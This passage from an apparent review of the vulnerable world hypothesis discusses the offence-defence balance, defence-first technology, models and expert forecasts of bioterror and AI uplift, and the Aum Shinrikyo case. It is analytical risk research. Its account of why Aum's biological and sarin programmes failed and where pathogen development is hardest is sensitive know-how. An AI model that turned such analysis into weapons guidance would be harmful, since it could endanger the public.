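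A good map would also be useful to attackers, a problem that Ćirković does not discuss. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by producing dangerous information. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) addresses this problem by comparing how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. It draws on the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasted open-source software with military defences. Publishing software code tends to help defenders, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers can repair the ones that people report. An army gains little from publishing the location of its landmines, because outsiders can tell it little that would improve its defences.

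By this test, researchers should disclose a danger if a defence against it is feasible. A warning about a gap in existing vaccines might lead to a better vaccine, but a warning about easy nukes would only have shown people how to make them. Keeping the map secret would be difficult, because everyone who funds, regulates or carries out research would need to consult it. Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom says that scientists' public argument over whether to publish certain bird flu experiments drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. Governments could instead publish only broad guidance, such as "do not make uranium enrichment easier", which would teach attackers almost nothing. That would steer research away from familiar dangers, but not from a complete surprise like easy nukes.

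### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

Whether a defence can catch up with a weapon depends on the offence–defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. Scholars of war often express it as a ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the ratio can change as both sides spend more, even if their weapons stay the same.

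They show this with a simple model of computer security. A "zero day" is a software vulnerability that an attacker has found and the defenders have not. Suppose a program has N vulnerabilities, of which the attacker finds A and the defenders find D, each at random. The defenders miss any given vulnerability with probability (N − D)/N, so the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N zero days.

If the program has ten vulnerabilities and each side finds two, the attacker expects 1.6 zero days. If each side finds five, the figure rises to 2.5. But if each finds nine, it falls to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first but later helps the defenders, because they eventually find nearly all the vulnerabilities.

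Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can concentrate troops wherever the defensive line is thin, but a border has a limited length, so a large enough army can defend all of it. In the 1930s France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of fortifications, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German army exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if France and Germany had both had twice the resources.

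This pattern arises if four conditions hold. First, fully defending any one point stops an attack there. Second, the defender can cover every point if it spends enough. Third, at lower levels of spending, the attacker can find gaps. Fourth, the attack does some damage if it succeeds at any point, and fails only if it is stopped at all of them.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition about covering every point. Suppose interceptors hit nine times out of ten. If the attacker fires ten missiles and the defender fires ten interceptors, one missile gets through on average. If each side fires 100, ten get through. A warship could prevent this only by surrounding itself with a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in each other's way. More spending by both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker.

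*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that even in computer security, the result depends on defenders spending the money. The model also assumes that no new vulnerabilities appear, so in practice defenders have to find vulnerabilities faster than programmers create them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and terrorism to future research. Biology may resemble missile defence more than software, because a vaccine against one pathogen does not protect against many others, including some that nobody has made yet. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example that even a very capable AI model for predicting protein structure might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody had developed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage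 in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) recommends pushing the balance towards defence in computer security, whatever the current balance is. Between states, a small push might make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a modest army is then enough to deter an attack. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short, with relatively small losses. They do worst in between, where they have to arm heavily to keep the peace and fight large wars when it breaks down. This finding is a poor guide to weapons that could kill a billion people, because any war fought with them would cause huge losses.

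### Building the defences first

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that people should keep speeding up technology but concentrate on technologies that make it easier to defend against harm than to cause it. He calls this approach "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It is close to Bostrom's differential development, but puts less emphasis on slowing anything down.

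Buterin's case for defensive technology is also political. He prefers it to centralised control, according to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin champions decentralized defense against AI risks*. He believes that good defences and decentralised power support each other, because people who can protect themselves have less need of a strong authority.

Defence has several advantages over the other remedies. Nobody has to identify the attacker in advance, and one country can start without waiting for a treaty. Many defences are also useful even if no attack comes. Bostrom recommends better monitoring of disease outbreaks, stronger public health services and better air filters, all of which would help against natural epidemics. Some defences can be sold for profit. 80,000 Hours reported that Entrepreneur First, a company that helps to create start-ups, has launched a programme for defensive technology.

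Societies can also adapt so that a successful attack does less harm, by storing food, keeping spare hospital capacity, and making sure that essential services can run without their usual computers. This resilience matters to the vulnerable world hypothesis because Bostrom defines devastation by deaths and lost output. The same attack might kill 20 per cent of humanity if food supplies broke down, but 5 per cent if they held. AI could help with some of this work, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the same tools may help attackers. For example, software that finds vulnerabilities for defenders to repair can also find them for criminals to exploit.

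Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, do not think defence-first development will be enough. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they argue that attack appears much easier than defence for some emerging technologies, such as biological weapons. They also expect that, with little regulation, companies will openly release highly capable AI models that could help people make such weapons. Weak defences in one field could be enough to make the whole strategy fail, since excellent computer security does not protect people from an engineered disease.

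This is a serious objection, but defence only has to succeed in every field where a failure could devastate civilisation, and there may be few of these. In biology, a vaccine that scientists must design for each new pathogen will always start late, whereas air filters could be in place before anyone knew which airborne pathogen was coming. Filters would do nothing, however, against a disease that spread through food or water.

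Barnett and Scher would rather build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. That would require much more cooperation between states than exists now. In addition to defence, Buterin's 2025 essay proposes legal liability for people who build, supply or use AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" that would work through industrial computing hardware, according to a summary by the news site Coinlive.

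### Collapse without an attacker

All these remedies address dangers from particular technologies. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that a civilisation could also collapse from accumulating too many harmless ones. As technologies come to depend on each other, a failure in one can spread to the rest. He suggests that if technological development continues indefinitely, this fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

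He illustrates the process with farming. A family farm once needed people, draft animals, and a blacksmith to make ploughs and horseshoes. If the animals died, the family could often borrow others from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised computer chips and software that runs on distant servers. If the servers fail, a dairy farmer may not know what feed is in stock or how much to order, and every other farm that uses the software has the same problem that day.

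Manheim gives a basic formula for the chance that a system fails when it needs all of its N parts. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, that chance is 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N). If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a system with ten parts has about a 10 per cent chance of failing, and a system with 100 parts has a 63 per cent chance.

If each of the 100 parts has an independent, equally reliable backup, the chance of failure falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. The argument therefore depends on whether people will pay for backups and whether those backups are independent. Manheim expects competition to favour efficiency, which usually means removing spare capacity. He accepts that computer networks are robust, but points out that engineers designed them to be, and that they planned for the faults they expected. An unexpected fault could disable a part and its backup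 together.

He acknowledges that his hypothesis fails if new technologies make every critical system more robust, if society becomes so rich that spare capacity costs almost nothing, or if engineers become good at finding hidden weaknesses before they cause a failure. None of these seems impossible, and present trends are thin support for a claim as strong as "almost certain". The weaker claim, that interdependence adds to the risk, is much easier to accept. It complicates the defence-first approach, because every new protective system can itself fail, and people may come to depend on it. Surveillance would not help much either, since a failure may involve no plot to discover.

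### Changing what people want

The last remedy in this group is to change people's motives. How well it could work depends on how many people would have to change. If one attacker could end civilisation, persuading almost everyone would not be enough. Bostrom expects that even halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk only slightly.

Ćirković is more hopeful, arguing that totalitarian governments and ideologies create a significant share of the people who would destroy the world, so resisting totalitarianism would reduce their number. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Even a believable story is not evidence of how often this happens. His argument is more useful as a warning that governments may create more of the people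 they are trying to catch if they respond to the danger with oppressive surveillance.

Far fewer people would have to change their minds to reduce the danger between states. Bostrom writes that the "safe first strike" scenario would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thinks this shift would be difficult to bring about, but easier than reforming almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

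Mass temptations leave far more room for failure than a pathogen that one team could release. In Bostrom's example, an action that saves people money is ruinous only if half of humanity takes it, so nearly half could give in without disaster. But he thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent of income might tempt enough people, which is under $300 a year for somebody who earns $30,000. He sees little prospect of making people much more altruistic, because advertisers, religious organisations, schools and social movements already compete to influence what they value.

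It may be easier to reduce the temptation to use a harmful technology than to make people kinder. Suppose that a harmful process saves people 5 per cent of their income, and an inventor develops a harmless substitute that saves them 4.5 per cent. The harmful process then saves them only an extra 0.5 per cent, which might be too little to tempt half the world. This kind of differential development is especially promising because most people don't want to cause harm and will switch if the safe option is nearly as good. A tax on the harmful process would have a similar effect, but only if enough countries imposed it. Bostrom suggests that a modest increase in goodwill could help indirectly, by making people more willing to support such cooperation.

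## Mathematical models and expert forecasts of misuse

Mathematical models of misuse mostly depend on how many people could cause a catastrophe and how likely each of them is to do it. John Sotos, a physician in the California National Guard, built one of the simplest to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2018) suggests that a civilisation usually develops advanced biotechnology before it settles other planets, and that somebody then uses the technology to destroy the civilisation. He applies the same model to Earth.

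### Small chances and large numbers

Sotos calls the number of actors able to end civilisation E, and the yearly probability that any one of them does so P. A given actor holds back for a year with probability 1 − P. Civilisation survives for y years only if all E actors hold back in every one of those years, so the chance of survival is (1 − P)^(Ey). This falls to a half after about 0.7/(E × P) years, which is the median survival time. (The 0.7 is roughly the natural logarithm of 2.)

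Sotos puts E at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. He expects biotechnology to raise it enormously. Because nobody can count the people able to use a weapon that does not exist yet, he counted scientists who might be able to use one. He searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on "genetic techniques" from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, 179,765 of which appeared on at least five articles.

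With 179,765 actors, a P of one in ten million gives a median survival time of about 39 years, and a P of one in a hundred million gives about 390 years. The median can make the danger look more distant than it is, since even the lower P gives a 5 per cent chance of disaster within 29 years. An even chance of surviving 1,000 years would require a P below about one in 260 million.

Neither input is a measurement. E is a proxy, because people who write about genetic techniques can't necessarily build and release a devastating pathogen, and Sotos says that far fewer people engineer organisms. He calls his count a maximum because some authors publish under more than one name. But publishing under several names can also lower the count, since someone with three articles under each of two names is left out.

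P is a guess. It covers every reason for a disaster, from hatred and mental illness to incompetence. For example, P would be one in ten million if one scientist in a million cannot be deterred, the rate Bostrom finds plausible for people in general, and such a person has a 10 per cent chance of acting in any year. Both numbers are judgements, and the second is invented for this example.

### Testing the assumptions

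Sotos assumes that every attempt succeeds. If only one in a hundred did, the median of 39 years would become about 3,900. All the factors multiply, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the median tenfold.

He also assumes that actors decide independently. Suppose that 1,000 actors each have a one in 1,000 chance of attacking this year. If they decide independently, civilisation has a 37 per cent chance of surviving the year. If they all attack together or not at all, perhaps because a war would provoke them all, the chance is 99.9 per cent, although each actor is still as likely to attack. Imitation could raise the risk, because a failed attack might inspire others. Sotos leaves out the effects of near misses.

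The basic model holds E and P constant, which Sotos admits is unlikely in a real civilisation. If the number of capable people grew by 2 per cent a year, his formula for growth would cut the median of 39 years to 29, and the median of 390 years to about 110. He warns against using the formula over very long periods, because the number of capable people would become absurdly large.

In the model, defences lower E because a person whose attack cannot succeed no longer counts. Sotos doubts that defences would keep E at zero for long. If living things have a million different weaknesses and each takes a year to fix, the danger lasts a million years. A defence also has to reach people in time. After an attack, somebody must detect and identify the disease, develop a remedy, and then manufacture and distribute perhaps billions of doses. Sotos also imagines people refusing a vaccine because it would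 prevent them from later having a cancer treatment that uses specially designed, easily spread viruses.

Still, a defence that arrives late can prevent most of the danger. If complete protection arrived after 30 years, the chance of disaster before then would be 42 per cent with the higher P and 5 per cent with the lower one. The case for building defences first is therefore strong in this model, provided complete protection is possible.

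People differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and for a given average P, these differences lower the chance of survival. With two actors who each have a 50 per cent chance of attacking, the chance that neither does is 25 per cent. If one is certain to attack and the other never will, the average is the same but the chance of survival is zero. The effect is tiny when even the most dangerous actor is unlikely to attack in any given year. If one person carried the whole risk posed by the 179,765 scientists, about 1.8 per cent a year, the median survival time would still be about 38 years.

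Sotos concludes that any spread of values around an average P makes matters worse. This is wrong if the spread comes from uncertainty about a P that all actors share. Suppose that P is equally likely to be one in ten million or one in a hundred million. The chance of surviving 200 years is about 3 per cent at the higher value and about 70 per cent at the lower, so the correct answer is their average, 36 per cent. Putting the average P into the formula instead gives 14 per cent. Nearly all the long-run chance of survival comes from the possibility that people are less dangerous than feared, which a single best guess for P leaves out.

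### Cooper's 8,000 years

Sotos extended an earlier model. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, Cooper (2013) argues that every species that reaches space will soon understand its own genetics, and will destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone.

According to Sotos, Cooper modelled a population of 10 billion that grew by 2 per cent a year. Each person had a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a pathogen that killed, on average, half the population. The population took a mean of 8,000 years to fall below 4,000, which Cooper defined as extinction.

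With these numbers there would be about 1,000 releases in the first year alone, so this result is less hopeful than it sounds in comparison with 39 years. An average release would kill half of the people alive, more than three times the share in Bostrom's definition of devastation. Ten in a row would leave fewer than 10 million people.

Extinction could still take thousands of years because fewer people means fewer releases. A population growing by 2 per cent a year doubles in 35 years, so it can recover if a pathogen kills half of it every 35 years. At one release per ten million people per year, a population of roughly 300,000 would face releases about that often. For most of the 8,000 years, therefore, the population would be a small remnant, surviving until a run of bad luck wiped it out. Such a remnant is unlikely to keep the laboratories needed to design new pathogens, so the 8,000-year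 figure is a poor guide to extinction as well as to collapse.

### Does halving the number of attackers help?

In Sotos's model, one attacker is enough to cause devastation. Bostrom leaves open how many it would take, so he thinks halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

Halving the number of attackers lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number needed for devastation could lie anywhere from one to a thousand, with each of the three orders of magnitude equally likely, the chance of devastation falls by 10 percentage points. If the range runs from one to a million, the chance falls by 5 points. Both figures assume that the actual number of attackers lies inside the range. Removing 99 per cent of the attackers, which is two orders of magnitude, would lower the chance by 67 points in the narrower range and 33 in the wider one.

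These reductions are in percentage points, so they amount to a 5 or 10 per cent cut in risk only if devastation was already nearly certain. If the chance was 20 per cent, the same reductions would remove between a quarter and a half of the risk. Reducing the number of attackers therefore looks more worthwhile than Bostrom's figure suggests.

Halving E looks even better in Sotos's model, where it doubles the median survival time. If P is one in ten million, halving E cuts the risk over a century from 83 per cent to 59 per cent. If P is one in a hundred million, it cuts the risk from 16 per cent to 9 per cent. But if the danger lasts 500 years at the higher P, halving E only lowers the risk from 99.99 per cent to 98.9 per cent. Reducing E is therefore most useful where the risk is already low, or where people only have to survive a limited period until a defence is ready.

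### Working from past attacks

Another kind of model starts with past attacks, so it needs no estimate of E or P. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* includes such a calculation, based on studies of chemical and biological terrorism. In those studies, deaths roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold rise in the death toll makes an attack about three times rarer. The probability that an attack kills more than N people is about 1 divided by the square root of N. For 5 billion deaths, this is 0.000014.

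The same rule implies that one attack in 35,000 would reach Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths. At the assumed rate of one attack a year, devastation would occur about once every 35,000 years. Sotos's model gives an average wait of about 56 years with the higher P and 560 years with the lower one, so the two approaches' estimates differ by a factor of 60 to 600.

Neither estimate deserves much trust at this scale. The power law extrapolates from attacks with perhaps a thousand casualties to one with a billion, and it assumes that future attackers will have much the same tools as past ones. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* itself calls the extrapolation naive. Sotos instead assumes that a new technique will give many people the means to end civilisation. The choice between the two estimates depends mainly on how likely such a technique is, and neither model can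 help determine that.

### Powerful and weak attackers

Sotos treats all his actors as equally capable, but a government laboratory can do far more than a hobbyist. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) allows for this with a "risk chain", a series of steps that an actor must all complete successfully to cause a biological disaster. The chance of passing a step rises along an S-shaped curve with the actor's power, meaning skill and resources. It is close to zero for actors far too weak for the step and close to one for those who find it easy. There are many weak actors and only a few powerful ones.

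A simpler version with invented numbers shows how the length of the chain changes who is most dangerous. Suppose a million weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance of passing any step, and 100 powerful actors each have a 90 per cent chance. If all of them try, the expected number who succeed is:

| Steps | Weak actors | Powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 90 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
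| 5 | 10 | 59 |
| 6 | 1 | 53 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 43 |

Each extra step removes 90% of the weak actors but only 10% of the powerful ones. Weak actors are the greater danger when there are four steps or fewer, and powerful actors are the greater danger when there are more.

Sandberg and Nelson conclude that if a disaster happened, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though there are far more weak actors. But if causing a disaster took fewer steps, weak actors could quickly become the more likely source. In their example, a company that carried out one step without screening its customers would make weak actors ten times as likely to succeed, but would hardly change powerful actors' chances. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one matters most, so making an easy step easier changes little.

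The model compares possible culprits but doesn't estimate the probability of a disaster. The example also assumes that every actor tries to cause one. Governments may be less willing than individuals to release a disease that could infect their own people, which would again make it more likely that the culprit is a weak actor.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step is so much harder than the rest that only well-funded programmes designed to do harm could get past it. He sets out to refute the claim that weak actors make up most of the danger, which he attributes to Sandberg and Nelson. They found the opposite, so his conclusion is closer to theirs than he suggests.

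This step is finding out whether a new organism will spread. Montague argues that the answer depends mostly on the hosts and surroundings, which are far more complex than the organism. The virus that causes COVID-19 has about 25 genes, while the people it infects have about 27,000, and how it spreads also depends on their behaviour. No one could have predicted from the virus's genes alone that people without symptoms would pass it on. A designer would therefore need tests in realistic conditions, which are slow and expensive. Montague recommends that intelligence agencies look for the large programmes that could run such tests, rather than restrict the many people who work in biotechnology.

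He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, based on judgement rather than measurement. An attacker could also avoid the problem by copying a pathogen that already spreads. Montague replies that doctors would recognise a known disease and often know how to treat or prevent it. Vaccines exist even for smallpox, which he considers the main known pathogen that an attacker would need biotechnology to obtain. His reply is reasonable if the concern is the end of civilisation, but it is less reassuring about an epidemic that kills a few million people.

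### From AI tests to expected deaths

A model of those smaller epidemics comes from GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance. Several AI companies test whether their systems could help someone make a biological weapon, but the test scores do not show how many people might die as a result. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to convert such scores into estimates of risk. The main model covers only "lone wolf" attacks, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic.

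Righetti divides potential attackers into three groups by education. For each group, he estimates how many could make a virus in a laboratory, how many would be caught or stopped, and how many would try each year. He then multiplies by a 20 per cent chance that an attack starts an epidemic. The estimates draw on past cases, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

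He compares present conditions with a future in which AI models coach people in both laboratory work and planning. He defines that future by two test results. In a randomised trial, AI would enable an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. A panel of experts would also judge attack plans made with AI's help to be "satisfactory". His main inputs, before and after this change, are:

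| Group | Size | Could make a virus | Would try, per million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

In Righetti's estimate, the number of people who could carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he considers less likely to try. Without further safeguards, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values this increase at about $100 billion a year, which matches the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety policy. If AI also helped attackers discover dangerous viruses, he estimates that expected deaths would reach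 50,000 a year.

The ranges around these figures are wide. Righetti's 90 per cent interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent at present, and from 0.15 to nearly 13 per cent with AI coaching. The top of the present range is above the central estimate for the AI scenario. Doubling the model's assumed likelihood that people would attack would double all the risk estimates. The relative increase from AI is less sensitive to such changes, because errors that affect both scenarios equally cancel out. It depends mainly on how many more people AI would make capable of an attack and whether those people would want to carry one out. Tests of AI models can help answer only the first question.

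Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were a 0.1 per cent chance per year at present and 0.6 per cent with AI coaching. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers used Righetti's framework.

Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths from an epidemic of this kind, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. Even the top of that range is less than a hundredth of Bostrom's threshold, so the model does not estimate the risk to civilisation. However, a rise in smaller attacks would suggest that the barriers to larger ones were also weakening.

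### What experts expect

In a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The main question was how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

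The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent. This rose to 1.5 per cent if an AI model could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The general forecasters gave similar answers.

The experts were fairly optimistic about safeguards. They put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. They lowered this to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

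Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. If the experts' answers were reliable, estimates of the risk should then have moved towards 1.5 per cent.

A newer survey suggests that they did not. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a similar question about 2028, and the median forecast was again 0.3 per cent. The new question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The respondents to the two surveys may have had different views. But people may also take a capability less seriously once an AI model has it and nothing terrible has followed, in which case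 their earlier conditional forecasts were a poor guide to their later beliefs.

The agreement on 0.3 per cent also hides large differences between forecasters. In the newer survey, a quarter of them gave 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter gave 1 per cent or more, a two-hundredfold difference. Both surveys asked about human-caused outbreaks, and Parry and colleagues explicitly included laboratory accidents, so their figure overstates what forecasters expect from misuse alone. Accidents may matter less for larger disasters. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that deliberate misuse is much more likely than an accident to cause a catastrophe that kills a substantial share of humanity.

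*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on an earlier forecasting tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part in 2022. Both groups considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

### Testing the forecasters

Forecasts of rare disasters are difficult to check. If the true chance of an outbreak is 0.3 per cent a year, there is a 97 per cent chance that a decade will pass without one. If it is 1.5 per cent, five times as high, the chance is still 86 per cent. Ten years without an outbreak would therefore do little to show which figure was more accurate. Even a century without one would be only about three times as likely at the lower figure as at the higher.

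Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict something that could be checked much sooner, the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the novices with AI to complete all three core tasks, and 12 per cent of those with only the internet. In the trial, about 5 per cent of the AI group and about 7 per cent of the internet-only group did so, a difference that was not statistically significant.

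The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. Their medians were 40 per cent with AI and 30 per cent without it, compared with 16 and 8 per cent for the superforecasters. The groups of forecasters were small, so this ranking is uncertain, but it suggests that knowing how to do laboratory work may not make someone good at predicting how well novices will do it.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered the outbreak question again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 kept them the same, and the group's median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent. Their record on the trial gives some reason to listen to them, but predicting how novices perform over eight weeks is different from predicting whether somebody will start an epidemic, which also depends on motives,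 the police and luck.

Forecasts can be useful even when the forecasters have no track record on the question itself, because they show how widely informed people disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median forecast of the risk of an outbreak then roughly doubled, to 0.7 per cent. If the forecasters are right, laboratory skill is one barrier among several, but the trial did not test how skill affects the risk of an outbreak.

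Some older forecasts were too vague or too cautious to learn from. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts saw a 50 per cent chance of an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five years. A single forecast of 50 per cent gets the same score whether or not an attack happens. He also points out that researchers using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions because they put in different numbers.

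### The Rees–Pinker bet

A forecast can remain unsettled even when it has a clear question and a firm deadline. In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Pinker disagreed, partly because nothing like it had ever happened and few people want senseless destruction.

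COVID-19 easily passed a million casualties before the deadline. But Rees would win only if the pandemic began with a human error, such as a laboratory leak, and scientists had not established whether it did. UnHerd described the bet as unsettled after the deadline, and Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, was still discussing whether it was time to choose a winner. Before any decision, the science writer Matt Ridley thought that Rees deserved to win but would probably have to pay.

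## Case histories and counts of people who sought mass killing

Modellers and forecasters have had to guess how many people would try to kill on a vast scale, and how far they would get. A few people have tried, and the best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a team that interviewed senior members, some of them on death row, between 2008 and 2012. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives an unusually detailed account based on those interviews, but it relies heavily on prisoners' memories, and the man who ran the biological programme refused to talk to the team.

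### A cult with money and scientists

Aum began as a small yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. Its founder was Chizuo Matsumoto, a nearly blind acupuncturist who later called himself Shoko Asahara. He taught non-violence at first. By the end of 1989, Aum had about 4,000 members, and 390 of them had cut off their families and given the group everything they owned.

Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how Asahara's aims changed as the cult grew. Asahara first said that he and his followers could prevent a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about.

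The violence also grew gradually. In 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a religious exercise, and the leaders secretly burned his body to avoid bad publicity. A few months later they strangled his friend, who wanted to leave the group. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Asahara told the killers that an enlightened person could save a sinner's soul by killing him.

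In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara won 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes. He decided that the public was not worth saving. In the spring of that year, the cult started work on a biological weapon.

Aum Shinrikyo had far more expertise, members and money than most violent groups. Its inner circle included a physicist, a doctor, a chemist and a virologist, and by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan. It could spend millions of dollars on weapons. Some of its other projects were fantasies, such as giant mirrors in space that would burn people with reflected sunlight.

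The cult's first biological attempt was with botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. In 1990 it brewed hundreds of tonnes of liquid that it hoped contained the toxin, and sprayed it from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Danzig and colleagues estimate that there were 20 to 40 releases. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but he showed no sign of poisoning.

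Members of the cult Aum Shinrikyō visited Congo in October 1992 to look for the Ebola virus, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. The next year the cult sprayed a foul-smelling slurry of anthrax bacteria from the roof of its building in a residential part of Tokyo. The bacteria were a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. Two former leaders said that the group knew it was a vaccine strain but thought its virologist, Seiichi Endo, had made it deadly. This attack and several others with the same material hurt nobody.

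The cult's chemical programme did better. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, made 10 to 20 grams of the nerve agent sarin in 1993, and his superiors then asked for 70 tonnes. The cult built a factory for this, which the UN estimated was worth $30 million, but it never produced any sarin. In June 1994 members released laboratory-made sarin in the city of Matsumoto, where they wanted to murder judges who were about to rule in a case involving the cult. The wind carried the gas into nearby homes, killing eight people and injuring 200, but the judges survived.

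On 20 March 1995, five members of Aum Shinrikyo punctured bags of sarin on underground trains in Tokyo. Thirteen people died, and more than 6,000 sought treatment or compensation. Danzig and colleagues think probably only a few hundred of them had severe physical injuries.

### Why the biological programme failed

A trained chemist could learn most of what he needed from published work, but growing dangerous bacteria takes practice. Danzig said at the report's launch that "you need to have a hands-on feel" for it, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank that published the research. Skill that people pick up by doing a job and cannot easily write down is called tacit knowledge. The cult put Endo in charge of bacteria, though he had trained with viruses.

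Tsuchiya could also find out fairly quickly whether he had succeeded, while Endo could not. The cult tested its botulinum liquid on more than 2,000 mice. Most were unaffected, but a few died, so it was still possible to hope that the liquid worked. When the anthrax failed, Endo blamed the sprayer and others blamed the bacteria. With both agents, the cult went on to mass production without establishing that what it had made was effective.

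The way Aum Shinrikyo was organised also hindered its weapons work. To keep the work secret, the leaders used people they trusted instead of looking for the right experts, and they built equipment that they could have bought. Endo owed his high rank largely to his religious standing and his fundraising, so his programme survived its failures. Tsuchiya, who ranked lower, lost an argument about production methods to two men who, he said, knew nothing about chemistry. Before an attack in December 1993, an engineer warned that the first sarin truck would catch fire. His superior ignored him, the truck caught fire, and one of the attackers survived only because he got an antidote.

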